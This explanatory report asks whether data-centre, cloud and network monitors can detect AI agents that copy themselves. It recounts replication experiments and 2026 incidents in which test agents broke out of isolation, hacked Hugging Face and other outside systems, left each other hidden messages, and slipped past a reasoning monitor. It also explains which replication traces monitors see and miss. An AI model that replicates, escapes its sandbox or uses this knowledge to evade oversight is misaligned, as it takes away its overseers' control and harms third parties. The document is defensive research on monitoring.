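# Can infrastructure-level monitors reliably flag autonomous AI replication?

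## What autonomous replication is and where infrastructure can observe it

An AI system replicates autonomously when it gets a working copy of itself running on additional machines without human approval. A system that does this is a replicator, whether it acts on its own initiative or because a person launched it for that purpose. Researchers have mostly studied whether a given model could replicate if it tried. The people who run data centres, cloud services and networks may be able to notice the attempt. They would use an infrastructure monitor, a detector that works from traffic, account and hardware records and has no access to the model's reasoning.

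*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), a Palisade Research study, says a replicator has to transfer model weights, a harness and a prompt. The weights are the file of learned numbers that makes up a trained model. They are the largest part of a copy, ranging from a few gigabytes to more than a terabyte. The harness is the software that lets the model run commands, keep notes and use tools, and the prompt is the written instructions that set its task.

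### The steps of replication

Air and colleagues had models break into deliberately vulnerable servers and install copies there, and they tracked eight milestones, from finding the target's web application to a copy that answers requests. The AI Security Institute's *RepliBench*, a set of tests that the British government body published in 2025, divides the ability into obtaining weights, replicating onto new computers, obtaining money or computing power, and persistence. For someone who watches machines instead of testing models, the two schemes come down to five steps:

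1. Obtain the weights. The agent copies them from the machine it runs on, steals them from a protected store, or downloads a public model.
2. Obtain a machine. The agent rents one, which takes an account, a means of payment and often an identity check, or it breaks into one that belongs to somebody else.
3. Install the software. This means the harness and an inference server, the program that loads the weights and answers requests.
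4. Start the model. The weights load onto one or more GPUs, the chips that do most AI computation, and a test request gets an answer. Air and colleagues count a replication as successful at this point.
5. Keep it running. The copy has to survive restarts, hold on to its access, cover any bills and avoid attention.

The order can change. In the Palisade experiments the break-in came before any copying of weights.

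The AI Security Institute reasons that a model that fails some of the component tasks probably cannot replicate at all. A monitor likewise has to recognise only one of the steps, but engineers routinely carry out all of them. When its traffic rises, a company that serves a model obtains more machines, copies the weights onto them, starts an inference server and keeps it running, often with an unattended script. This differs from replication only in that a human approved it, and that approval is not visible in network traffic.

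### The worry about shutdown, and what developers made of it

Someone can stop an agent on one machine by turning the machine off, but once copies run on machines with different owners, someone has to find and disable every copy. The best-known version of this worry is the 2024 "rogue replication" threat model from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. According to Air and colleagues, METR defined autonomous agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown as a distinct class of threat.

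Large AI developers write safety frameworks that tie dangerous abilities to precautions, and two of the most prominent now give replication less weight than they once did. Anthropic at first made autonomous replication a trigger for its "ASL-3" protections, a stricter set of security and deployment measures. In October 2024 it demoted replication to a "checkpoint" that did not by itself require those protections, and in the February 2026 rewrite it dropped replication from the thresholds, according to Air and colleagues. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force from 8 July, does not restore it. The thresholds in that version cover chemical and biological weapons, misaligned systems in high-stakes settings, and automated research. The misalignment threshold concerns sabotage that raises the odds of a global catastrophe and does not mention copying or escape,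 so it does not clearly cover a replicating model.

OpenAI made a similar move in April 2025 with version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework*. The three Tracked Categories are biological and chemical capability, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. "Autonomous Replication and Adaptation" is now a Research Category, which *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes as an area that could pose severe harm but does not yet meet the criteria for tracking. The framework therefore no longer makes a model's release depend on its ability to replicate.

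That may not last. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published in August after a security incident involving the model library Hugging Face, OpenAI promised to evolve the framework. In late September, according to its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, the company was still working out how to codify its new training safeguards. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written in May 2026 to meet new legal requirements, also still covers the underlying fear under another name, defining "loss of control" to include the inability to shut a model down.

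People who build monitors should probably not treat a model's release as evidence that it cannot replicate, since a developer could measure the ability, find it high and still release the model within its own rules. These two companies' frameworks also don't bind a person who downloads somebody else's model and launches it as a replicator.

### Three kinds of replicator

What a replicator copies determines most of the traces it leaves.

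A closed-weight model is one whose weights the developer keeps secret. To copy itself fully, it would have to get those weights out of the developer's systems. Customers use such models through an API, which accepts requests over the internet but gives no access to the weights, so Air and colleagues had Claude and GPT models copy the weights of Alibaba's Qwen instead. A closed-weight model that copied itself would most likely already be running inside the developer's network or have broken into it. The copying would leave conspicuous traces because the weights file is very large, few places hold it, and the copy needs powerful hardware elsewhere, but the most informative traces would appear at a single company.

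An agent built on an open-weight model does not need to steal its weights, because anyone may download them. It can copy the weights from machine to machine or download a fresh set from a public library. Agents did both in the Palisade experiments. In most successful runs, the agent copied the weights directly from the first machine. In a smaller number, it worked out, without anyone suggesting it, that the same model was available on Hugging Face and downloaded it from there. The smallest model that succeeded has 27 billion parameters, or about 54 gigabytes at the common two bytes per parameter, and ran on a single data-centre GPU. A transfer of that size is not unusual in a cloud.

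Claude did not, strictly speaking, copy itself when it installed Qwen, a different model, on a hacked server. That distinction matters for judging Claude but hardly affects monitoring, because the break-in, the file transfer and the busy GPU look the same either way.

The lightest replicator copies only its prompts, its memory (the notes it has saved) and its harness, and calls a model over the internet. It fits in a few small files and needs no GPU, so it can run on almost any cheap machine. But it depends on the company that serves the model, which can cut it off if it can tell which account to close. A replicator with its own weights doesn't have this dependency. Air and colleagues note that their copies needed nothing from outside once the transfer was complete. Prompt worms, which are malicious instructions that spread from one AI application to the next, are a related threat but fall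 outside the definition because no model or agent copies itself.

### Who can observe what

The developer's own data centre is the best place to observe a closed-weight model being exfiltrated, because the developer owns the machines, holds the encryption keys and can log every read of the weight files. Anthropic (2026) still lists non-binding security plans from October 2024 on its policy web page. They include temporary and narrowly limited access to weights, central storage of security logs, automated detection of access to critical assets, and fake model weights as bait. The fake weights are a good idea because hardly anyone has an honest reason to open them.

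Isolation helps in the same way, because a single outside connection is enough for an alarm when none is legitimate. OpenAI trains its models in environments without internet access and automatically stops a job if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

A developer can monitor the model itself as well as the infrastructure it runs on. OpenAI runs detectors on a model's internal activity as it produces each token, or fragment of text, and has automated investigators read its available reasoning. Cloud providers and network operators cannot do this with a customer's model. Encryption hides little from a developer on its own research machines, and customer privacy is an issue mainly where the developer serves outside users. However, a developer cannot track weights that have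 left its network or observe an open-weight model spreading on other people's computers.

A cloud provider knows who opened an account, how they pay, which machines they rent and for how long. It also has records of how much data moves between which addresses, and it can measure how hard its hardware is working. CoreWeave, a company that rents out GPUs, says it continuously evaluates every node (each server in its clusters) and tracks the long-term health of its GPUs so that it can replace failing machines. A provider can learn little from such readings about what a customer is computing. Encrypted connections hide the content of transfers from the provider, and disks encrypted with the customer's own keys hide the files. Some processors also encrypt memory while a program runs. Even where a provider could look inside a customer's virtual machine, customers pay on the understanding that it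 will not. The provider can therefore see that a GPU is under heavy load, but not whether it is running a replicating AI or a bank's chatbot.

Each provider also sees only its own part of a chain of copies. In one Palisade run, a model copied itself across four machines that the researchers had rented from three companies, in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. Only one of the three jumps began and ended at the same provider.

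Network operators, meaning internet service providers and the companies that carry traffic between them, see the widest range of activity but in the least detail. They can record the addresses at each end of a connection, its timing and its volume. The usual encryption hides the contents, so a transfer of 54 gigabytes of model weights looks much like a backup. A virtual private network, which relays traffic through an intermediary, also hides the true destination. Privacy law and customer contracts often limit how far operators may inspect or keep even these details, and many operators keep records of only a sample of the traffic.

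At the opposite extreme, the owner of a single device with full administrative rights can in principle list every file and running program, because encryption in transit ends at the device, but few owners look. A replicator that has taken over the machine may hold the same rights, and can then alter the logs or disguise its program. Root access, the highest level of control over a machine, was one of Air and colleagues' eight milestones. The owner also cannot tell whether the same thing is happening on a thousand other devices.

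The match between observer and replicator is uneven:

| Observer | Closed-weight model copying its own weights | Agent carrying or downloading open weights | Agent copying only prompts, memory and harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Reads of the weight files, a large outbound transfer | Nothing, unless it happens on the developer's machines | Requests to its model, if the agent uses that model |
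| Cloud provider | A large inbound transfer, then heavy use of many GPUs | A transfer of ordinary size, then a busy GPU | A small machine with light traffic |
| Network operator | A long encrypted flow from the developer's addresses | An encrypted flow like any download or backup | Small, repeated connections to a model service |
| Device owner | Very little, since few private devices could run it | Large new files, a new server program, a busy GPU | Small new files, a new background program |

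### What would make a monitor reliable

Every monitor judges observations, such as one account's activity during one day. Four quantities describe how well it does this. The detection rate is the probability that an observation belonging to a replication event raises an alarm. The false alarm rate is the probability that a harmless observation raises one. The base rate is the share of all observations that belong to a replication event. Precision is the share of alarms caused by a replication event, which is what the person answering the alarms experiences.

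A monitor can have a perfect detection rate and still raise mostly false alarms. Suppose 1,000 people leave a shop in a day and two of them are stealing. The security gate at the door beeps at both thieves and at one in a hundred honest customers, or about ten people. The guard hears about twelve beeps and finds two thieves, a precision of one in six. After a few weeks of searching innocent people's bags, the guard starts waving everyone through. Security staff call this alert fatigue, the decline in attention and response among people who receive many false alarms. The gate's precision is low because thieves are rare, and replication events among the accounts of a large cloud provider are presumably far rarer.

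To be reliable in practice, a monitor must therefore catch most replication events early and raise few enough false alarms that operators and customers will tolerate them. A high detection rate alone does not meet this standard, nor does a low false alarm rate quoted without the base rate. "Early" should mean before the first copy has produced many more. The Palisade chain made its three jumps in 2 hours and 41 minutes, less than an hour for each, so a monitor that evaluates accounts once a day could raise its first alarm after the third copy was already running.

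## What replication experiments and escape incidents would have shown a monitor

In two sets of laboratory experiments in 2026, AI agents replicated from start to finish. That same year, several agents under test broke into systems outside their test environments. The experiments show the traces that copying leaves, but no security team was watching. Real security teams had the chance to notice the break-ins, which involved no copying.

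### Copying from server to server

In most of the Palisade experiments, Air and colleagues ran two containers, which are walled-off environments that behave much like separate machines, on one GPU server. The first held the agent and a set of model weights, and the second held a web application with a deliberate weakness. A single prompt told the agent to exploit the weakness, get login details and install a complete copy of the model in the second container, and no human intervened after that. The researchers ran more than 1,000 experiments with different models, prompts and weaknesses.

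Claude Opus 4.6 produced a working copy in 81% of the runs it did not refuse, and GPT-5.4 did so in 33%. Both copied the weights of Qwen3.5-122B-A10B instead of their own. Qwen3.6-27B copied itself in 33% of its runs. Some models refused often (GPT-5.4 refused 46 times out of 82), but they did so inconsistently, and rewording the task as a competition or a safety test could get past the refusals.

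Failed attempts leave traces too, so a monitor would have had more to detect than the success rates suggest. Claude Opus 4.5 attempted the task 37 times. It finished copying the weights in 32 runs and started an inference server in 26, but the copy answered a request in only six. In the other 20 runs with a server, someone watching the machine would have seen a full transfer and a new server program, but no working replica. The larger Qwen model often failed earlier. In 21 of its 47 runs, it took full control of the target but never copied the weights, so the break-in was the only trace. An alarm on such a run should probably count as a true alarm when scoring a monitor, since the machine's owner would want to know even though replication failed.

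Failures also accumulate along a chain. The three-jump chain across rented machines was a single demonstration with Qwen3.6-27B. When the researchers chained copies of the larger Qwen model in containers, 9% of attempts succeeded at the second jump and 6% at the third. At those rates, a replicator needs about 11 to 17 attempts on average for each new copy, though stronger models would need fewer.

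Air and colleagues name four signals that a defender could observe: large file transfers, unusual patterns of GPU use, new processes running vLLM (a widely used program for serving models), and network scanning, in which a program contacts many addresses to see which respond. They inferred these signals from what the agents did, and did not measure how much any of them stands out from normal activity.

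They also give four reasons why detection is hard, which deserve different weights.

- **Varied transfer methods.** The agents moved about 119 gigabytes with three different file-copying methods or downloaded the weights from Hugging Face. A rule that looks for one program would miss the others. A monitor that counts bytes has less of a problem, because every method puts the same 119 gigabytes on the new machine. The downloads do cost it something, though: when a copy fetches its weights from a public library, no large transfer connects it to the machine it came from.
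- **Varied set-ups.** Each copy had its own folders, start-up scripts and configuration files. This defeats a search for known file names but makes little difference to someone reading GPU load.
- **Overlap with legitimate work.** Engineers routinely take the same steps. This looks like the most serious of the four obstacles, since collecting more detailed traffic records does not remove it.
- **Speed.** Each copy took 30 to 60 minutes, whereas companies typically take days to detect an intrusion.

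A real replicator of this kind would likely be slower than the one in the laboratory, and it would do far more scanning for targets. The agents in the experiments knew their target's address, and in the chain the researchers had stored the next machine's address in advance. A replicator on the open internet would have to find servers that have suitable GPUs, accept outside connections and have an exploitable weakness. Air and colleagues think this search is probably the main bottleneck, but they did not test it at scale.

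### Spreading through a company network

In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026), Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, a team led from the University of Toronto, built an agent that finds its own targets. The agent is a worm, which is malware that spreads by copying itself from machine to machine. Older worms exploit a fixed list of weaknesses, but this one used an open-weight model to work out a new approach to each machine. The researchers released it 15 times, for seven days each, into an isolated network of 33 virtual machines that imitated a company's servers, workstations and small connected devices. On average, it gained full control of 23.1 machines and replicated to 20.4 of them. The longest chains reached a seventh generation of copies.

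The worm's model needs a GPU, but 28 of the 33 machines had none. A copy on one of those machines sends its requests to a GPU machine that the worm already controls. Such a copy resembles the lightest replicator described earlier, except that no AI company can cut it off, because the model also runs on stolen hardware. On most infected machines, a monitor would therefore detect a small installation followed by a steady stream of requests to another machine, but no transfer of weights.

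The main runs did not include that transfer, even on the five machines designated as having GPUs. The researchers had only 30 GPUs for many parallel networks, so they served the model from a shared pool. They tested the full installation separately, with GPUs physically attached, and it succeeded in 68.8% of 32 attempts. They say the shared pool may have made the spread look faster than it would be for an attacker who starts with one GPU.

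The worm was nonetheless much slower than the Palisade agents. It took about five days to reach half the network and averaged roughly one new copy every eight hours over the week. Each target required hundreds of calls to the model, and 56% of the attempts to take control of a machine failed, often because the model wrote faulty code. Other copies then tried again. Guan and colleagues note that this pace gives defenders more time than older worms did, but they expect the advantage to shrink as hardware and models improve. A monitor that reviews each machine's activity once a day would have been too slow for the Palisade chain but would have had several chances to flag this worm.

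The traces were also unusually plain, because the researchers left out concealment on purpose. They didn't want to publish a better weapon. The worm did not encrypt its communications, disguise its code or hide its use of the hardware, and nobody instructed it to cover its tracks. As a result it behaved consistently in three ways:

- its copies called back to other machines on non-standard ports (ports are the numbered channels on which a computer accepts connections);
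- it automatically added its own login keys to the machines it took over;
- it tried the same stolen passwords on one machine after another.

Guan and colleagues describe these three patterns as concrete targets for network monitoring and intrusion detection, but warn that they come from the prototype's limited scope. A future worm could use the administrator rights it already obtains to clean logs, imitate legitimate traffic or set up covert channels. Some of the patterns are probably harder to give up than others. An attacker can easily change a port, but stolen passwords are one of the main ways to move between machines.

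On several occasions during the experiment, the agent rewrote its own code after a failed attempt, sometimes to get around security controls on the machine it occupied. The researchers therefore probed each machine independently to confirm an infection instead of trusting the agent's logs. They also enforced the network restrictions from the hypervisor, the software layer that runs the virtual machines and that a program inside one of them should not be able to reach. A cloud provider's monitor needs the same separation, so it should rely on the provider's own records of network traffic and not on logs from the machines being monitored.

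### What neither study measured

Both teams made replication easier than it would be outside the tests. Every target had at least one planted weakness, and the Palisade targets kept their login details in places where real web applications rarely expose them. Neither test network had any intrusion detection or other active defence. In both studies, humans also gave the agents the task of spreading. According to Air and colleagues, the AI Security Institute has seen no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its evaluations. The experiments therefore measure what happens when somebody launches a replicator, and give little evidence of how often a model would start replicating on its own.

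These choices have opposite effects on how much evidence a monitor would see. A replicator attacking hardened targets would fail more often and leave more evidence of those failures, while one that tried to hide would leave less evidence of all its activity.

Neither study ran a detector, and their records are not enough to test one fully. Someone could measure a detector's detection rate by rerunning the experiments, recording the traffic, and counting the replications it catches. Measuring its false alarm rate also requires harmless activity, and the test networks had no ordinary work going on in them. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that a production network would mix vulnerable machines with hardened systems and benign traffic. Palisade has published its test set-up, and the Toronto team plans to release its test network, but only vetted researchers may request the worm. Someone building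 a monitor could run either test network alongside recorded traffic from a real data centre. A cloud provider would learn more from that fairly cheap experiment than from another demonstration that models can replicate.

### Who noticed when agents got out

In the 2026 incidents, agents entered systems without permission and took passwords, data and code. None of these incidents was replication, because the agents did not install working copies of themselves elsewhere. They did carry out some of the earlier steps of replication, such as finding other people's machines, getting into them and keeping access, and they did this on networks full of ordinary traffic.

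The best-documented case is the intrusion into Hugging Face in July. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, in an environment meant to have no open connection to the internet. The agents could use a store of software packages called Artifactory, and they exploited weaknesses in it to get out. According to OpenAI's technical report, people and monitoring tools noticed parts of this several times:

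- Around 26 May, an internal team observed agents leaving each other messages in Artifactory and reaching the internet without permission.
- On 27 June, a security tool raised an alarm about a port sweep, a scan for machines that accept connections. Responders traced it to a hacking test whose agents were using Artifactory to communicate and to reach other parts of the network. On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop.
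- On 5 July, an alarm followed an outage that the agents' heavy use of Artifactory had caused. Responders found that somebody had administrator-level control of the service, took it offline and fixed the weaknesses they knew of. Tests resumed on 7 July.
- On 19 July, a security tool flagged unusual API calls related to identities, meaning the accounts and roles that control access. The next day, OpenAI connected its models to the Hugging Face intrusion.

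By then, 12 days had passed since the agents reached the internet through another weakness on 8 July. The 27 June alarm is the most useful one for monitor designers to study. The detector worked, and responders found the right source within the company. But hacking tests normally produce scanning, so the alarm presumably looked like an expected side effect. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response. The 19 July alarm came from agents attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure and was unrelated to the outbound connections to Hugging Face. OpenAI found the link only when staff discovered Hugging Face passwords and keys among the files they had preserved.

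Hugging Face, the victim, was the first to notice the intrusion. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company credits a system that uses a language model to sort through security records, and says that a correlation between several signals exposed the intrusion. The agents entered its production systems on Saturday 11 July, and Hugging Face cut their access on 13 July, about two and a half days later, according to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. The company then changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend had delayed its response.

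The agents were noisy, taking about 17,600 actions during the whole attack, most of which failed, as Fortune (2026) reported from Hugging Face's account. Other parts of the attack would have been hard to detect. The agents controlled the machines they had taken over through a script that checked a public Hugging Face dataset for new commands every five seconds, so the traffic went to Hugging Face's own service. They also downloaded a private 731-megabyte file, which is large for a stolen document but less than 1% of the 119 gigabytes that the Palisade agents moved. A monitor that flags only transfers the size of a large model would have missed it.

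Anthropic instead found its incidents in transcripts, the logs of what the model wrote and did. It began searching its own hacking tests on 23 July, after OpenAI's disclosure. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 runs and by the next day had identified three incidents, the earliest from April. A misconfiguration had left the test machines connected to the internet, although Anthropic and its testing partner both believed they were isolated. Anthropic notified the three affected organisations on 27 July. The two it managed to reach had not noticed anything.

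That search missed a set of transcripts. In August Anthropic found a fourth incident among them, from January of that year. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts in two stages. The first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and no others as severe. The first scan is comparable to a simple infrastructure monitor. It discarded 98% of the transcripts, but the rest still needed a reviewer able to read millions of them.

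A much simpler check, an alarm on any outside connection, could have revealed all four incidents while they were happening, because the machines were supposed to have no internet access. The runs lasted between 10 and 34 hours, and in one of them the model scanned about 9,000 targets. Anthropic says that it and its partner could have reviewed the network logs more thoroughly. But the people in charge believed the machines were isolated, so they had little reason to set such an alarm.

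Network records also have an advantage over monitors that read a model's written reasoning. Anthropic later tested monitors of this kind, which read the reasoning after the fact, and found that they would have missed the most serious incident. Claude Mythos 5 had uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry for Python software, while repeatedly writing that its surroundings were simulated. On that basis, the monitor labelled the run harmless. A log of connections to PyPI would have been the same whatever the model wrote.

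PyPI's security systems automatically removed the package after about an hour, by far the fastest reaction in any of these cases, but fifteen systems had already downloaded and run it. The removal did not lead anyone back to the agent, whose role emerged only from Anthropic's review in July.

Testers cannot rely on isolation when a test needs the internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate incident, reported by the AI Security Institute on 4 August, in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online during a test. The testers had deliberately given it internet access, so a monitor would have had to distinguish permitted connections from forbidden ones.

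In the Australian Medicare case, the agent may have left almost nothing for a monitor to notice. The Australian government opened an investigation in September after an OpenAI agent accessed government health portals, including one for Medicare statistics, according to *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026), where "replication" means reproducing incidents, not AI systems copying themselves. The access took place in June, and the government learned of it about three months later (Information Age, *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, 2026). Wang and colleagues do not say who first noticed. They rebuilt the incident offline and ran five current models on it. In 14 of 15 sessions, the agent entered the restricted area using a sign-in saved in the browser. If the real agent did the same, the portal recorded a visit from a user with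 a valid login.

Among the outside organisations, Hugging Face detected an intruder within days, PyPI removed a file within an hour, and two others noticed nothing until Anthropic told them. Hugging Face had a staffed security team, automated analysis and a very active intruder. The organisations in Anthropic's cases had weak passwords or pages that required no login, and their monitoring may well have been weak too. A replicator looking for machines would tend to end up on networks like theirs, which is a reason to place monitors with cloud providers and network operators instead of relying on each machine's owner.

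### The trace of each step

Any single step of replication could also be an engineer's work, but a combination of several on one machine within a few hours seems rarer: a login from an unfamiliar address, the arrival of a model, a busy GPU, and then scanning and an outgoing transfer about the size of the model. Neither research team tested how often harmless work produces that sequence. The table divides the five steps of replication more finely, and its last row covers a new copy starting the process again.

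| Step | Trace | Harmless activity that leaves the same trace |
|---|---|---|
| Copy weights from another machine | Tens or hundreds of gigabytes between two machines within an hour | Backups, or moving a model to new servers |
| Download weights from a public library | A large download from a site such as Hugging Face | A developer trying out a new model |
| Search for a machine to break into | Connections to many addresses or ports in a short time | Security audits, authorised hacking tests, internet surveys |
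| Break into a machine | Many failed requests, then a login from an unfamiliar address | Mistyped passwords, staff who are travelling, faulty scripts |
| Rent a machine | A new account that immediately starts a GPU server | A new customer with a deadline |
| Install the software | A new login key, package downloads, a new server program | Automated installation by the owner's engineers |
| Start the model | Full GPU memory, a short test request, then sustained load | Launching a chatbot, or restarting one after an update |
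| Use a model on another machine | A steady stream of small requests to a GPU server or model service | Any office program with an AI feature |
| Keep the copy running | Short connections at fixed intervals, a program that restarts itself, a new administrator account | Software updaters, equipment monitoring, a new employee |
| Repeat from the new machine | An outgoing transfer about as large as the one that recently arrived | Software that copies a model to more servers when demand rises |

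## Choosing between known signatures, anomaly detection and rules of permitted behaviour

Every trace of replication could also have a harmless explanation, so a monitor needs a standard to compare activity against, and security engineers use three. Signature detectors flag activity that matches something known to be harmful. Anomaly detectors flag departures from what usually happens on the same machine or network. Detectors built on rules of permitted behaviour flag anything outside a written list of what the owner allows. Many products combine these methods, but each method produces different errors, and which errors an operator can tolerate depends mostly on where the monitor runs.

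### Signatures of known files

An analyst makes a signature by obtaining a harmful file and recording something that identifies it. This may be a stretch of code that ordinary programs don't contain, or a hash, which is a short number computed from the whole file that changes if any byte changes. The antivirus company sends the signature to its customers, and the software on each machine checks files against the signatures it has received.

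Two different files almost never share a modern hash, so a file whose hash matches a known file's is almost certainly the same file. Antivirus companies also keep lists of files they know to be harmless. According to AV-TEST's *Endurance test do security packages constantly generate false alarms*, products check unrecognised files against an online database, and only unregistered files need a new assessment.

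The same exactness makes signatures easy to escape. *Computer Viruses* (Cohen, 1987) gives a toy example of a virus whose first line is always 1234567. A program that refuses to run any file with that first line stops the virus completely, until the attacker changes the line to 123456.

A replicator has few fixed features that a signature could match. Hashes of popular open-weight models would be easy to compile, but a match would show only that a machine holds a popular model, and slightly retraining the model or storing its weights at lower precision changes the hash. The harness is even harder to match, because its files can differ from one copy to the next, as they did in the Palisade experiments. Signatures also require access to the file, which a network operator carrying encrypted traffic does not have. They are still useful against a replicator that somebody has already caught, since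 whoever launched it may reuse the same tools.

### Cohen's proof that no detector is perfect

Cohen also proved that nobody can write a program that identifies every virus without error. A virus, in this proof, is a program that modifies other programs to include a copy of itself. The argument runs by contradiction:

1. Suppose a perfect detector exists. Given any program, it always answers correctly whether that program is a virus.
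2. Write a new program that contains the detector and runs it on the new program itself.
3. If the detector answers "virus", the new program does nothing harmful. If it answers "not a virus", the new program infects another file.
4. The detector is wrong in both cases, so it was not perfect.

The construction also works for replication if the new program copies itself to another machine instead of infecting a file. Selcuk, Orhan and Batur review similar results for other tasks in malware analysis, including detecting code that acts only when triggered.

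Watching behaviour instead of code does not solve the problem, because detection then depends on defining legitimate use. Cohen's example is a compiler, which turns what programmers write into something a computer can run. A compiler that compiles a new version of itself meets the definition of a virus, yet programmers do this on purpose. The same difficulty arises with an engineer's script that copies a model to more servers.

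The proof shows that no detector can be right about every possible program. It does not rule out detectors that are allowed to make mistakes, such as one that catches every virus by flagging every program, and it does not show how often a good detector would be wrong about the programs people actually run. Cohen suggested accepting some false alarms and some missed viruses to catch a large number of viruses. He also pointed out that a detector can be built for any particular virus, although some virus can evade any particular detector.

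The proof matters less for an infrastructure monitor than it might seem, because it concerns predicting what a program will do, while the monitor records what machines have already done. Even a perfect analysis of the program would not show whether a human had approved the copying.

### False alarms in commercial products

Independent laboratories regularly test antivirus products for false alarms and find very few on harmless files. In March and April 2026, the German laboratory AV-TEST checked 16 products for company computers for false alarms by copying nearly 1.5 million harmless files to the machines, installing dozens of applications and opening 500 websites. Several products wrongly flagged a single file, and there were no other false alarms (Selinger, 2026, *16 security solutions for Windows 11 clients in companies*). AV-TEST's *Product Review and Certification Report* (2026), from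 a test of 16 home products in May and June, gives an average of two false detections among 1,223,746 files, or about 1.6 per million.

*Malware Protection Test* (2026), from the rival laboratory AV-Comparatives, found more variation, with between 2 and 54 false alarms for each of 20 consumer products and an average of 14. It doesn't give the number of clean files, so readers can compare products but can't calculate false-alarm rates. Kaspersky's product raised two false alarms and protected against 99.97% of 10,000 malware samples. Panda's raised 54 and protected against slightly fewer samples, 99.17%.

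Modern antivirus products don't rely only on signatures, and their looser methods seem to cause many of their false alarms. AV-Comparatives' *Details of False Alarms* (2026) lists the name each product gave to each file it wrongly flagged. Of Malwarebytes' 23 false alarms, 14 have names containing "Heuristic", "AI" or "MachineLearning", which suggest a general rule or a trained model rather than a match with a known file. Products also make the same mistakes, with 15 of the 20 flagging a harmless package called Thinkgrinder. Some products share a detection engine, and AV-Comparatives complains that vendors increasingly copy each other's verdicts. An operator who requires two monitors to agree before acting may therefore gain less than expected.

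There are two reasons not to expect similar figures from a replication monitor. First, antivirus products can look up most common files on a list of clean ones, and AV-Comparatives warns that false alarms can rise when a machine is offline and cannot reach the list. No such list exists for cloud customers' activity. Second, the laboratories leave out the hard cases. AV-TEST's *Test modules under Windows usability* explains that the testers remove "gray area" files, such as remote administration software and password recovery programs, to count only unambiguous mistakes. Nearly everything a replicator uses is in this grey area, including remote logins, file-copying tools and model servers.

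The part of AV-TEST's report closest to replication monitoring tests for false warnings while someone installs and uses legitimate software. The tested product raised none, but the samples numbered only 20 in one set and 36 in another. A product that wrongly flagged 5% of ordinary programs would still have about a one-in-six chance of raising no false warnings on 36 of them. The report's impressive rates per million apply to files and shouldn't be quoted for behaviour.

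### Anomaly detection

An anomaly detector needs no description of the attack, only a record of normal activity. Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues (1996), in *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes*, built one from system calls, which are the requests a running program makes to the operating system, for example to open or read a file. Their method has two stages:

1. Run the program normally and record its system calls in order. Slide a short window along the record and note, for each call, which calls come one place later, two places later and so on. These pairs form the database of normal behaviour.
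2. Slide the same window along a new record and count the pairs that are missing from the database.

In their worked example, the normal record is *open, read, mmap, mmap, open, getrlimit, mmap, close*, and each call is paired with each of the next three calls. If the fourth call changes from *mmap* to *open*, four of the 18 pairs do not occur at the same distance apart in the normal record, a mismatch of 22%.

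The researchers mainly tested this on sendmail, a program that delivers email. They sent 112 artificial messages meant to cover its normal uses, which produced more than 1.5 million system calls but only about 1,500 database entries. Almost no new pairs appeared after roughly the first 3,000 calls, but the successful attacks produced new pairs, with a mismatch of 0.3% to 5.3% at the longest window.

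Normal mail scored zero, but only because the researchers had added each new normal pair to the database as they found it. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about false alarms, though it is good evidence that attacks leave a trace. Hofmeyr, Forrest and Somayaji (1998), in *Intrusion Detection using Sequences of System Calls*, later also collected normal behaviour from people's everyday use of the programs, which is a more realistic baseline.

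One of the 1996 results shows why false alarms are hard to avoid. The researchers set up a forwarding loop, in which two mailboxes keep sending each other the same message. This is a configuration mistake, not an attack, but it produced a mismatch of 2.3%. An attack that used email to overwrite files produced 0.3%, and an attack on a printing program produced 2.2%. A threshold low enough to catch either attack would also have flagged the loop.

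Forrest and colleagues also expected their method to miss an intruder who logs in with another user's password, because the programs still run normally. A replicator with a stolen login key could likewise copy its weights using the same tools as the machine's administrator.

### Why machine-learning detectors stayed in the laboratory

The normal behaviour of a network is much harder to record than that of a single program such as sendmail, which does a limited number of things, because a network carries the traffic of thousands of programs and people. By 2010 researchers had published many detectors that used machine learning to find anomalies in network traffic, often with good test results, but few operators used them. Sommer and Paxson (2010) set out to explain why in *Outside the Closed World*.

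"Outside the Closed World" argues that machine learning is best at finding more of what it has already seen. A spam filter learns from many examples of both spam and ordinary mail. An anomaly detector usually has examples only of normal traffic and has to treat everything else as suspicious. That is safe only in a "closed world", where the examples cover all harmless activity.

In real traffic, the volume of data, the length of connections and the mix of applications can change greatly within seconds or hours, even on one network. Averaging over longer periods can smooth out these changes, but a monitor for replication cannot wait long when a copy takes less than an hour.

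Errors also do more harm in intrusion detection than in most uses of machine learning. A bad product recommendation does an online shop almost no harm, but a false alarm takes up an analyst's time and a missed intrusion can do serious damage. A detector may therefore be useless even with an error rate that would be excellent elsewhere.

The semantic gap, as Sommer and Paxson call it, seems the most important of their points for replication. A detector can report that a transfer is unlike earlier ones, but the operator needs to know whether something is wrong, which depends on what the organisation allows. For example, a customer who launches a first chatbot produces a large anomaly, with a big download, a new server program and a GPU that goes from idle to fully loaded. More training data would help the detector measure how unusual this activity is, but would not help it determine whether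 the activity is harmful.

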